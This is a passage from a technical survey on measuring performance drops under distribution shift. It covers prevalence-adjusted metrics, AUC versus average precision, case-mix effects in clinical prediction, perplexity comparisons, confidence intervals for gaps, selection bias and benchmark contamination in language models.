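The correction is also useful when researchers have changed the prevalence themselves. They often keep every example of a rare class and discard most other examples. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision on such a test set is too optimistic. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a realistic test set needs about 10,000 healthy people for every sick one. The example classifier has a precision of 90% on a balanced test set, but in that population about one in 1,100 of the people it flags would be sick.

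However, adjusting to a very low prevalence magnifies small errors in the false-positive rate. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that errors from small test sets are often significant when one class is rare. Suppose a better classifier finds 90% of the sick and wrongly flags one of 500 healthy people. Its estimated precision in the same population is 4.3%. With two false alarms the estimate would be 2.2%, and with none it would be 100%.

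The choice of reference prevalence can also change which classifier looks better. A classifier that flags 60% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones has an F1 of 0.75 at 50% prevalence, compared with 0.90 for the example classifier. At 5% prevalence, its F1 is 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the example classifier. A paper that reports adjusted scores should therefore state the reference prevalence and explain why it suits the application.

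*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proves that macro precision, the average of each class's precision, still depends on prevalence even though it gives every class equal weight. In the example, it falls from 0.90 to 0.66 because precision for the sick class falls far more than precision for the healthy class rises. Macro recall, the average share of each class that the classifier gets right, stays at 0.90.

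With many classes, accuracy needs a similar correction. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, trained models to sort underwater photographs from a Swiss lake into 35 classes, mostly kinds of plankton. They tested the models on photographs from ten other days, when the mix of species was different. To see how much this mattered, they calculated an expected accuracy:

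expected accuracy = sum over classes of (share of the class in the new data × ID recall for the class)

The classifier's actual accuracy would have matched this figure if it had recognised each class as well as before, but it was consistently lower, by about as much as the whole drop from the ID test. Chen and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from changes in how each class looked. They could not completely separate the two causes, because days with an unusual mix of species also tended to have unusual-looking images.

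### Average precision or AUC for rare classes

Many researchers consider the AUC misleading when positive cases are rare, although it seems well suited to measuring a gap because it doesn't depend on prevalence. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, argues that the many normal cases can dominate it, and recommends the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates. In one of the paper's datasets, 0.17% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent. At that prevalence, the example classifier would still have an AUC of 0.90, but it would flag about 65 honest transactions for every fraudulent one it flagged.

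McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that rare positives are in themselves a reason to prefer average precision. They show that the two metrics have nearly the same formula:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases that score at least t]

Both averages are taken over the scores t of the positive cases, and FPR(t) is the share of negative cases that score at least t. Apart from prevalence, the only difference is that average precision divides FPR(t) by the share of all cases that score above t. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower average precision more than mistakes further down.

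Suppose a model ranks ten cases and puts the two positive ones second and sixth. Its AUC is 0.69 and its average precision is 0.42. Moving either positive case up one place raises the AUC to 0.75. Average precision rises to 0.67 if the higher-ranked one moves, but only to 0.45 if the lower-ranked one does.

McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. Average precision suits a laboratory that can afford to test only the most promising molecules. In cancer screening, the serious mistakes are low scores for sick patients, and average precision gives these the least weight. They recommend the AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind.

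They also found that average precision can favour groups with more positive cases. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, they made random changes to a model's ranking and kept the ones that most improved the chosen metric. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but selecting by average precision improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence.

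McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called average precision better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, medical statisticians Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) likewise see no grounds for calling the AUC misleading, though they agree that no AUC value can show that a model is useful.

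As its critics point out, the AUC gives little indication of how many alarms will be false. That is a reason to report precision at the prevalence users will meet, but average precision is still unsuitable for measuring a gap between test sets with different prevalences, even after adjusting for the chance level. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by prevalence to get an "enrichment ratio". For the example classifier, this ratio is 1.7 at the first hospital and 5.9 at the second, which turns a large apparent loss into a large apparent gain. The ratio can't exceed 2 at a prevalence of 50%, but it can reach 20 at 5%. Applying the chance correction used for accuracy, which rescales the score so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1, still gives a fall from 0.72 to 0.26.

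### The same cows among different negatives

Even when prevalence is constant, scores depend on what the negative cases are. Tommasi and colleagues tested cow recognition with 18 images with cows and 1,000 without in every test, so prevalence can't explain the drops in score. But each dataset supplied its own images without cows, and a classifier that has learned to tell cows from one dataset's negatives may fail on another's.

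Tommasi and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a fixed set of negatives, taken from the dataset the classifier was trained on. The cows still came from the other datasets. These are the percentage drops in average precision for classifiers that used neural network features.

| Training set | Negatives from each test dataset | Negatives from the training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MSRCORID | 78.2% | 41.3% |
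| SUN | 59.7% | 31.9% |
| ETH80 | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| PASCAL | 12.3% | 18.2% |

The MSRCORID classifier scored 97.7 on its own dataset. On the other datasets, it averaged 21.3 with their own negatives and 57.3 with MSRCORID's, so nearly half of its percentage drop came from the change in negatives. For the ETH80 classifier, which was trained on laboratory photographs, using ETH80's negatives hardly helped because it did not recognise the new cows. The PASCAL classifier did slightly worse with PASCAL's negatives, which suggests that these are harder than those of the other datasets.

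The effect also depends on the features. With older, hand-designed features, the ETH80 drop shrank from 92.6% to 33.3%, while the MSRCORID drop grew from 82.0% to 87.1%.

Reweighting to a common prevalence would change none of this, because it only adjusts how much the negatives count. Both sets of drops are useful. The first column applies to someone who wants to find cows in a new photo collection, because they will face that collection's negatives. The second is a better measure of how well the classifier's ability to recognise cows carries over.

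### Why similar patients are harder to rank

Researchers who test medical prediction models have long known that the mix of cases also affects the AUC. They call the mix of patients the *case mix* and usually call the AUC the c-statistic.

Suppose half the patients at one clinic have a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 90% risk. A model that gives every patient the correct risk has an AUC of 0.90. At another clinic, half the patients have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. The model still gives every patient the correct risk, but its AUC is only 0.60, because many patients who have heart attacks have a predicted risk no higher than that of many who don't. Prevalence is 50% at both clinics, so reweighting by prevalence would not remove the difference in AUC.

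Van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the kind of shift determines whether a model's AUC or its calibration should stay stable. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If another hospital sees more cases of the same disease (label shift), the AUC stays stable and calibration changes. In prognosis, characteristics such as age affect a later outcome. If another hospital has older patients but the same risk at each age (covariate shift), a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC can rise or fall.

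Real cases are rarely this clear, because a diagnostic model may also use causes of the disease, such as age. In data from 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models, van Amsterdam found that the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data contained no comparable measure of calibration.

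To separate case mix from errors in the model, researchers calculate a benchmark AUC. They take the model's predicted risk for each new patient and draw an outcome at random with that probability, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the event in about 30% of the draws. The AUC on these simulated outcomes is what the model would score on the new patients if its predictions were correct. The drop then has two parts:

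drop in AUC = (original AUC − benchmark AUC) + (benchmark AUC − actual AUC on the new patients)

The first part comes from case mix and the second from errors in the model. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) extends the idea from the area under the ROC curve to the whole curve.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested the benchmark on simulated patients. When they made the patients more alike but left the true effect of the risk factor unchanged, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark was also about 0.88. When they made the patients more varied and weakened the risk factor's true effect, the AUC stayed at 0.92 but the benchmark rose to 0.96, showing that the model no longer fitted.

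They found both patterns in real data on brain injuries. Their model predicted death within six months from age, movement and pupil response, and its original AUC was 0.71. The table shows two of the 14 studies they tested it on. The refitted AUC is the model's score after they re-estimated it on the new patients.

| Study | Actual AUC | Benchmark AUC | Refitted AUC | Drop from case mix | Drop from model errors |
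|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

SLIN has the larger total drop, but the model did almost as well there as was possible with those patients. In HIT II, the patients were more varied, which should have raised the AUC and hid most of the loss caused by the model's errors. However, the refitted AUC suggests that the benchmark of 0.77 is too high. The benchmark treats the model's predicted risks as correct, so a model that exaggerates the differences between patients has a benchmark it can't reach.

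*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 104 published models, in 158 tests on patients from clinical trials. The median AUC was 0.76 in the original studies and 0.64 in the new tests, with a median benchmark of 0.68. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to case mix. Calculating from the medians gives two thirds, but they come from partly different sets of models. For models of acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, with a median benchmark of 0.71, so almost all of the drop came from case mix. Patients in clinical trials tend to be more alike than those at an ordinary hospital, which makes them harder to rank.

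The models' calibration was also poor, but this was easier to repair. Adding one constant to all of a model's predictions on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor such as 1/19, reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%. This correction can't change the AUC, because it leaves the patients in the same order.

### Scoring each domain or pooling them

When an OOD test covers several hospitals or days, researchers can score each one separately and average the results, or pool all the examples and calculate one score. Chen and colleagues did both for their ten days of plankton images. BEiT, a standard image classifier, had an accuracy of 78.4% averaged over days and 78.2% pooled. Its macro-F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.516 averaged over days and 0.673 pooled. The gap between ID and OOD macro-F1 is therefore 0.157 larger with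 daily scoring, whatever the ID score, although the predictions are identical.

The difference arises because many classes have only a few images on a given day. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the images of one species and wrongly assigns 1% of all other images to it. On a day with 100 images of the species among 1,000, it makes 90 correct identifications and 9 false ones, for an F1 of 0.90. On a day with 10 images of the species among 1,000, it makes 9 correct identifications and about 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.62. The average of the two daily scores is 0.76, but the F1 for both days' images pooled together is 0.87. If the species is absent on some day, a single false identification makes that day's F1 zero.

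On one of the ten days, almost everything in the water was a type of filament the model recognised well. Accuracy for that day was high, but the F1 score was low because the other classes had so few images. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider the pooled score more informative for F1, though they generally prefer to treat the days separately because pooling hides how much performance varies between them.

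Pooling can also make a model look too good. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, with 10% sick at the first and 90% at the second, and a model recognises only which hospital an image came from. Within each hospital its AUC is 0.50, no better than chance. On the pooled images its AUC is 0.90, because most sick patients come from the second hospital and most healthy ones from the first. A pooled AUC is a poor summary when prevalence differs between domains. F1 has the opposite problem when domains are small.

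### Perplexity on different texts

For language models, a common metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts a text. The model reads the text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so perplexity rises when performance falls. The perplexity on new text minus the perplexity on familiar text is an unreliable measure of the generalisation gap, because some texts are less predictable than others, even for a perfect model.

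Coin tosses show this clearly. The best possible model of a fair coin has a perplexity of 2, while the best possible model of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a perplexity of about 1.38. The difference of 0.62 reflects only the coins. In general, the log of the perplexity is the sum of two parts:

log perplexity = unpredictability of the text + the model's excess loss

Log perplexity is the sum of two parts, the unpredictability of the text itself and the amount by which the model falls short of a perfect one. The first part changes with the text, and nobody knows its value for real text. A rise in perplexity from news articles to poetry may therefore mean that the model is worse at poetry, that poetry is less predictable, or both. Taking logs or percentages doesn't separate the two explanations.

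Log perplexities can be compared if the text stays the same. If a model trained on news and a model trained on poetry both predict the same poems, subtracting one log perplexity from the other cancels the unpredictability of the poems. The difference is a target drop, so it also depends on how good the comparison model is.

The two models must also divide the text into tokens the same way. Suppose two models give a document the same probability, with a natural log of −3,600. If the first model's tokeniser splits the document into 1,200 tokens, the average log probability per token is −3 and the perplexity is 20.1. If the second model's tokeniser produces 1,500 tokens, the average is −2.4 and the perplexity is 11.0. The second model looks far better, although both predict the document equally well.

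Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens removes this effect, because both models have the same denominator. Scores on different texts still aren't comparable, because medical notes and news articles differ in predictability per character, and in UTF-8 a Russian letter takes two bytes while an English one takes one.

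## Sampling error, model selection and summaries over several shifts

Even with a suitable metric and a fair baseline, a reported gap is an estimate, because another sample of test items would give a slightly different gap. Researchers can add further errors when they use the scores to choose which model to report or when they choose which shifts to test.

### Intervals for the two drops

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 ID items and 72% on 1,000 separate OOD items. The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For an accuracy p on n independent items,

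standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This is 1.26 points for the ID score and 1.42 for the OOD score. The two tests share no items, so their errors are independent and the squares of the standard errors add:

standard error of the drop = √(1.26² + 1.42²) = 1.90 points

The absolute drop is 8 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.7 points (1.96 standard errors). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same calculation for comparing two language models that answered different questions.

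With 100 items in each test, the drop is 8 points plus or minus 11.8, so the interval includes zero. With about 220 items per test, the interval around an observed drop of 8 points would exclude zero. But if the true drop is 8 points, tests of that size will detect it only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 440 items per test.

The percentage drop is 1 − O/B, so its interval depends on the ratio of the scores. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, ln O − ln B. A small error e in a score O changes ln O by about e/O, so each standard error has to be divided by its own score:

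standard error of ln(O/B) = √((1.42/72)² + (1.26/80)²) = 0.025

The ratio is 0.9 and its logarithm is −0.105. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.155 and −0.056, which correspond to ratios of 0.857 and 0.946. The percentage drop is therefore 10%, with an interval from about 5% to 14%.

Efird (2025), in *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power*, writes the same formula in terms of counts. The squared standard error is 1/720 − 1/1000 + 1/800 − 1/1000, where 720 and 800 are the numbers of correct answers. Using the numbers of wrong answers, 280 and 200, gives an interval of 1.19 to 1.64 for the error ratio of 1.4.

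These formulas are approximations for large samples. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing diagnostic tests, uses a more complicated interval for ratios because that interval performed best in a comparison of 73 methods.

### Original and altered versions of the same items

In a perturbed benchmark, the model answers each item in its original and its altered form. An item that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other, so an unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the drop. Only the items whose result changes affect the drop. If b of the n items go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right,

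drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n)

The second formula follows because each item contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the drop, and the variance of these values is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. The table shows three ways a model's accuracy can fall from 80% to 72% on 1,000 items.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
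| 80 | 0 | 8 ± 1.7 points |
| 110 | 30 | 8 ± 2.3 points |
| 224 | 144 | 8 ± 3.7 points |

In the last row, the result on the original item does not help predict the result on the altered one, so pairing brings no benefit. In the middle row, pairing also narrows the interval for the percentage drop, from 5–14% to 7–13%. With paired items, the log-ratio formula needs an extra term for the covariance of the two scores, as in *Applying the compound Poisson process model*, a paper on death rates.

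Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a paired difference from the two percentages alone. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows that readers can often recover the interval if the p-value is also reported. In one study of 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, 70% of those with a fungal infection died, compared with 50% of the others. From the published p-value of 0.023, Hirji and Fagerland worked out that in 20 pairs only the patient with the fungal infection died, and in 8 only the other patient did. These counts give a confidence interval of 3.5 to 37 points for the 20-point difference.

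The standard error needs a further correction when test items are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same problem arises if researchers write several altered versions of each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, each with all its versions, and measuring how much the result varies.

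### A study with 100 items per task

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested how typing errors affect language models. They altered a tenth of the words in each question, either replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The tasks were reading comprehension (BoolQ), everyday physics (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on only 100 items per task.

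The table gives the absolute drops in percentage points. Bold marks the drops that exceed the margin of error for separate items, which is 8 to 12 points for most of them.

| Task and alteration | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | GPT-5.4, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, keyboard | 8 | **11** | **19** |
| BoolQ, swap | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA, keyboard | **14** | **16** | 8 |
| PIQA, swap | 0 | 7 | 1 |
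| HellaSwag, keyboard | 6 | 6 | **23** |
| HellaSwag, swap | 1 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K, keyboard | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| GSM8K, swap | **18** | **15** | **23** |

The nine drops in bold are reliable, since pairing would normally only narrow their intervals. Another nine changes are five points or less, which is too small to establish with 100 items. Even in the best case, where only five answers change and all five get worse, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. Whether the remaining six drops, of six to eight points, can be established depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

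They conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, because keyboard errors lower its score by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. If all the tests are treated as separate samples, the difference is 5.5 points, plus or minus 6.8, an interval that includes zero. A paired analysis might exclude zero, but it would need the results for each question. The differences on the four benchmarks also add up to 22 points, of which 17 come from HellaSwag, and on PIQA the drop is smaller with reasoning.

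Their claim that GPT-5.4 with reasoning has the largest drop from keyboard errors of all the models is weaker still. Its average drop is 14.7 points, with a margin of error of about five, and the average drop for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, is 14.6. The sample supports the more modest finding that keyboard errors lower the average accuracy of GPT-4o and of GPT-5.4 in both modes.

Zhu and colleagues tested four smaller models on 1,000 items per task with three random seeds. One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 84.5% on unmodified GSM8K, 70.6% with keyboard errors, 56.9% with swapped letters and 84.0% with added filler words such as "um". The margin of error for a single set of 1,000 separate items is below four points, so the typing errors clearly did more harm than the filler.

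Dividing by a gap makes sampling error worse. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal processing with the corresponding parts from its processing of the clean question, and measured the share of lost accuracy this restored. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was 14 points on 100 items, and one replacement "recovered" −50% of it, with an interval from −300% to +18%. Zhu and colleagues warn that this ratio becomes noisier as the gap narrows.

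### Reporting the best of several models

Suppose ten models each have a true ID accuracy of 80%, and a researcher reports the one with the best ID test score. That model probably had some luck with the test items. If the ten scores' sampling errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. With 1,000 items, this inflates the baseline by 1.9 points, so a true gap of 8 points appears as 9.9. With 100 items, the baseline is inflated by 6.2 points.

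Models tested on the same items tend to have correlated errors, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation is 0.75, the inflation is half as large. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the model on one set of held-out ID data and measuring the baseline on another.

Choosing a model by its OOD test score has the opposite effect and makes the gap look smaller. If ten models each have a true OOD score of 72% and are tested on 1,000 items, the chosen model's score is too high by about 2.2 points, so the 8-point gap shrinks to 5.8. The researcher may also pick settings that suit only this shift, a bias that a larger test would not remove.

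### DomainBed and later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the selection rule matters. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several domains. One domain is held out for testing and the rest are used for training. They compared ordinary training with eight methods for generalising to new domains. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways.

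The table gives the resulting OOD accuracies, both averaged over all seven datasets and for one of them, Colored MNIST, where the digits' colours mislead a model in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every training domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
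|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is 11.7 points better than ordinary training when researchers choose the settings using the test domain, but no better when they use only held-out data from the training domains. Averaged over all datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. They also ask researchers to label results whose settings were chosen using the test domain, and to limit how often they consult that domain.

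*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing each model on several new domains, so that no single domain can determine its settings. On three domains of NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds, using the test domain to choose settings raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain could have its own model, but by 0.72 points when one model was used for all three.

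They also suspect that pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs gives models information about the test domains. On OfficeHome, a set of household objects in four styles, retraining only the last layer of such a model gave 67.9% OOD accuracy, and retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. When the pretraining used no labels, the figures were 43.4% for the last layer and 57.3% for the whole network. Much of the OOD accuracy of the models pretrained with labels therefore seems to come from that pretraining rather than from the training domains.

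The largest recent comparison only partly repeats DomainBed's result. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of data such as video and sound, using only the training domains to choose settings. In sentiment analysis, the best specialised method scored 66.6%, against 65.6% for ordinary training. In diagnosing motor faults, the same method scored 78.2%, against 69.9%, which seems to conflict with their summary that the gains are marginal. Another method had the best average for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound but the worst for motor faults, so a ranking from one task may not apply to another.

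### A benchmark that rewarded random answers

VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, is a striking case of fitting a method to a test. Its designers wanted to catch models that guess from a question's wording without using the image, so they rearranged an existing dataset, VQA v2, to make the common training answers for each question opening rare in the test. For example, if the answer to most questions starting with "Is there a" is "yes" in training, it is usually "no" in the test.

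Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that many published methods exploited this reversal, knowingly or not. To show how easy that is, they wrote a program that does not use the image. It counts how often each answer occurs in the training data for each question opening, then picks an answer at random, giving rare answers the highest probability.

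| Yes-or-no questions | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trained model | 79.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 points |
| Random answers, reversed | 55.4 | 83.3 | −27.9 points |

The random program scored higher on these questions than every published method in their comparison, the best of which scored 72.8%. The program's negative gap shows only that its author knew how the test differed from the training data.

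VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers also used the OOD test set to tune their methods. Teney and colleagues did the same with a simple method that discourages a model from answering correctly when the question comes with a random image. With the setting that gave the best OOD score, the gap over all questions fell from 25.9 to −1.1 points. OOD accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but ID accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, which are harder to guess, OOD accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

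Most papers missed this loss because they measured ID accuracy on a model retrained on the original VQA v2. Retraining reduces the measured loss from 10.5 points to 2.7, because yes and no answers are more evenly balanced in VQA v2 and the method has less to reverse. It also means that the ID and OOD scores come from different models, so their difference isn't either model's gap. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training examples and testing the same model on them and on the OOD test set.

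### Items, training runs and shifts

An interval based on the test items describes one trained model under one shift. To claim that a training method is robust, researchers also need to know how much the result varies when they retrain the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new random settings, starting weights and data splits, because one method can beat another just through a luckier search for settings. For one method on Colored MNIST, the average OOD accuracy was 29.0% with a standard error of 7.7 points, which more test images would not have reduced much.

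Language models add another source of variation, because they can give different answers to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), a model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported difference between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the error from having few questions. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

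To make a claim about new hospitals in general, researchers have to treat the tested hospitals as a sample. Suppose a model's accuracy drops by 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points at five randomly chosen hospitals, with 10,000 test images at each. The average drop is 8 points. For these five hospitals, the margin of error from sampling images is less than one point. For all hospitals, the standard error, calculated from the variation among the five drops, is 2.1 points. With only five drops, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average instead of 1.96, so it runs from about 2 to 14 points. Testing more hospitals would narrow this interval, but testing ten times as many images at the same five would hardly change it.

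### Averages, worst cases and curves

An average over shifts is useful to someone who will encounter them in the proportions used to weight the average, but it doesn't show whether the loss is evenly spread. A model that loses 8 points at each of four hospitals has the same average drop as one that loses 2, 2, 2 and 26, but the fourth hospital should not use the second model.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes Harmony, a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread over the parts of a benchmark. Each part gets a weight equal to its size, reduced if its accuracy is far from the average. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. But a model that does equally badly everywhere can score 1, and a benchmark whose two parts hold 90% and 10% of the questions gives only 0.47 even when accuracy is the same on both. Harmony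 can therefore indicate that an average may mislead, but it doesn't identify the weak part or show how weak it is.

The worst-case score does show this, and it suits a user who must avoid failure at every site. But it is sensitive to chance, for the same reason as the score of the best of ten models. If a model's true accuracy is 72% at each of ten hospitals and each test has 100 images, the lowest score will be about 65% on average. Researchers can correct for this by using half of each hospital's images to find the worst hospital and the other half to measure its score. The worst-case score also tends to fall as a benchmark adds shifts, so worst-case scores aren't comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of shifts.

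If researchers can vary a shift's strength, they can report a curve instead of a single gap. These are the drops in BoolQ accuracy for the four smaller models in Zhu and colleagues' study as the share of words with keyboard errors rises.

| Model | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 13.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 11.1 | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 29.0 |
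| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.3 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 32.9 |

Qwen3.5-9B has the smallest drop at a 5% error rate and the largest at 30%. The differences at 5% are within the margin of error, but at 30% its drop is clearly larger than Gemma's. Testing only one error rate could therefore make the two models look about equal or far apart, depending on the rate chosen.

A curve can also plot accuracy against the similarity between the training and test data. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models to recognise attributes such as an object's size, shape and colour. They varied how many attributes a test image could share with the closest training image. If a small blue cube can share two, the model may have seen small cubes and blue cubes, but never a small blue cube. No model generalised properly to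 images with entirely new attribute values, while nearly every model was perfect on familiar combinations. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared attributes. Earlier studies had used different points on this scale, so their results were not comparable.

None of these summaries corrects for a biased choice of shifts. Benchmark designers often look for shifts that lower performance, as Koh and colleagues did for WILDS, because a benchmark without a drop leaves nothing to improve. Suppose a model's drops at 100 hospitals are normally distributed around 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The five largest drops would average about 11 points. A benchmark made of those five hospitals is useful for testing remedies, but its average is a poor guide to the drops at the other 95. Adding test images or training runs at the same five would narrow the interval around 11 points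 but not move it closer to 3.

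## Language models, whose training distribution is unknown

An ID score requires held-out data from the training distribution. A large language model learns from a huge collection of text that its developer usually keeps private, so outsiders can't set aside a sample of it. Publishing the collection would only partly help, because it may include news, computer code and school exercises, and it is hard to say which texts are out-of-distribution for such a broad source. Developers also gather training text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted, so the model may have been trained on the test questions and their answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

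Because the training distribution is unknown, most studies use the score on an existing benchmark in place of an in-distribution (ID) score, and subtract from it the score on new or altered questions. Calderon and colleagues had a cleaner baseline for their few-shot models only because they treated the worked examples in the prompt as the source domain.

### What a drop from the original benchmark can mean

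Suppose a model scores 86% on a benchmark and 80% on new questions of the same kind. It may have memorised some of the original answers, the new questions may be harder, or their wording may suit the model less well.

Memorisation alone has a predictable effect. If a model has memorised a share m of the original answers, and gets a share a of all other questions right, then

drop = m × (1 − a)

With m = 30% and a = 80%, the original score is 86% and the drop is 6 points. The same contamination causes a drop of 18 points for a weaker model with a = 40%, but only 1.5 points for a strong model with a = 95%. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a strong model has not seen the test.

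Wording can affect the baseline too. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the score on a question as a sum:

score = ability on this question + shift due to its wording + random error

They assume that the shifts average to zero over all natural wordings of a question, but a benchmark contains only one wording of each. If those wordings happen to suit a model, its baseline is too high, and rewording the questions will tend to lower its score even if the new versions are no harder.

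### New and regenerated mathematics problems

Much of the research uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. By 2024, researchers had three ways to renew such a benchmark.

The first approach is to write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set that matches GSM8K in style and complexity. At least 21 models lost two percentage points or less. GPT-4 Turbo went from 89.8% to 89.5%, and Mixtral-8x22B from 76.7% to 74.8%, a loss that chance could explain (p = 0.13). Other models lost more, and the paper attributes part of their loss to memorisation. Llama-3-70B and Pythia-12B both lost 1.1 points, but Llama started at 81.7% and Pythia at 3.6%, so their relative drops were 1.3% and 31%.

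The second way is to change the details of existing problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets, each with one variant of every question. They tested 25 models and published two possible baselines, the score on all of GSM8K and the score on the 100 original questions.

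| Model | All of GSM8K | 100 originals | Variants | Drop from all of GSM8K | Drop from the 100 originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 85.3 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.9 | 88.0 | 82.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
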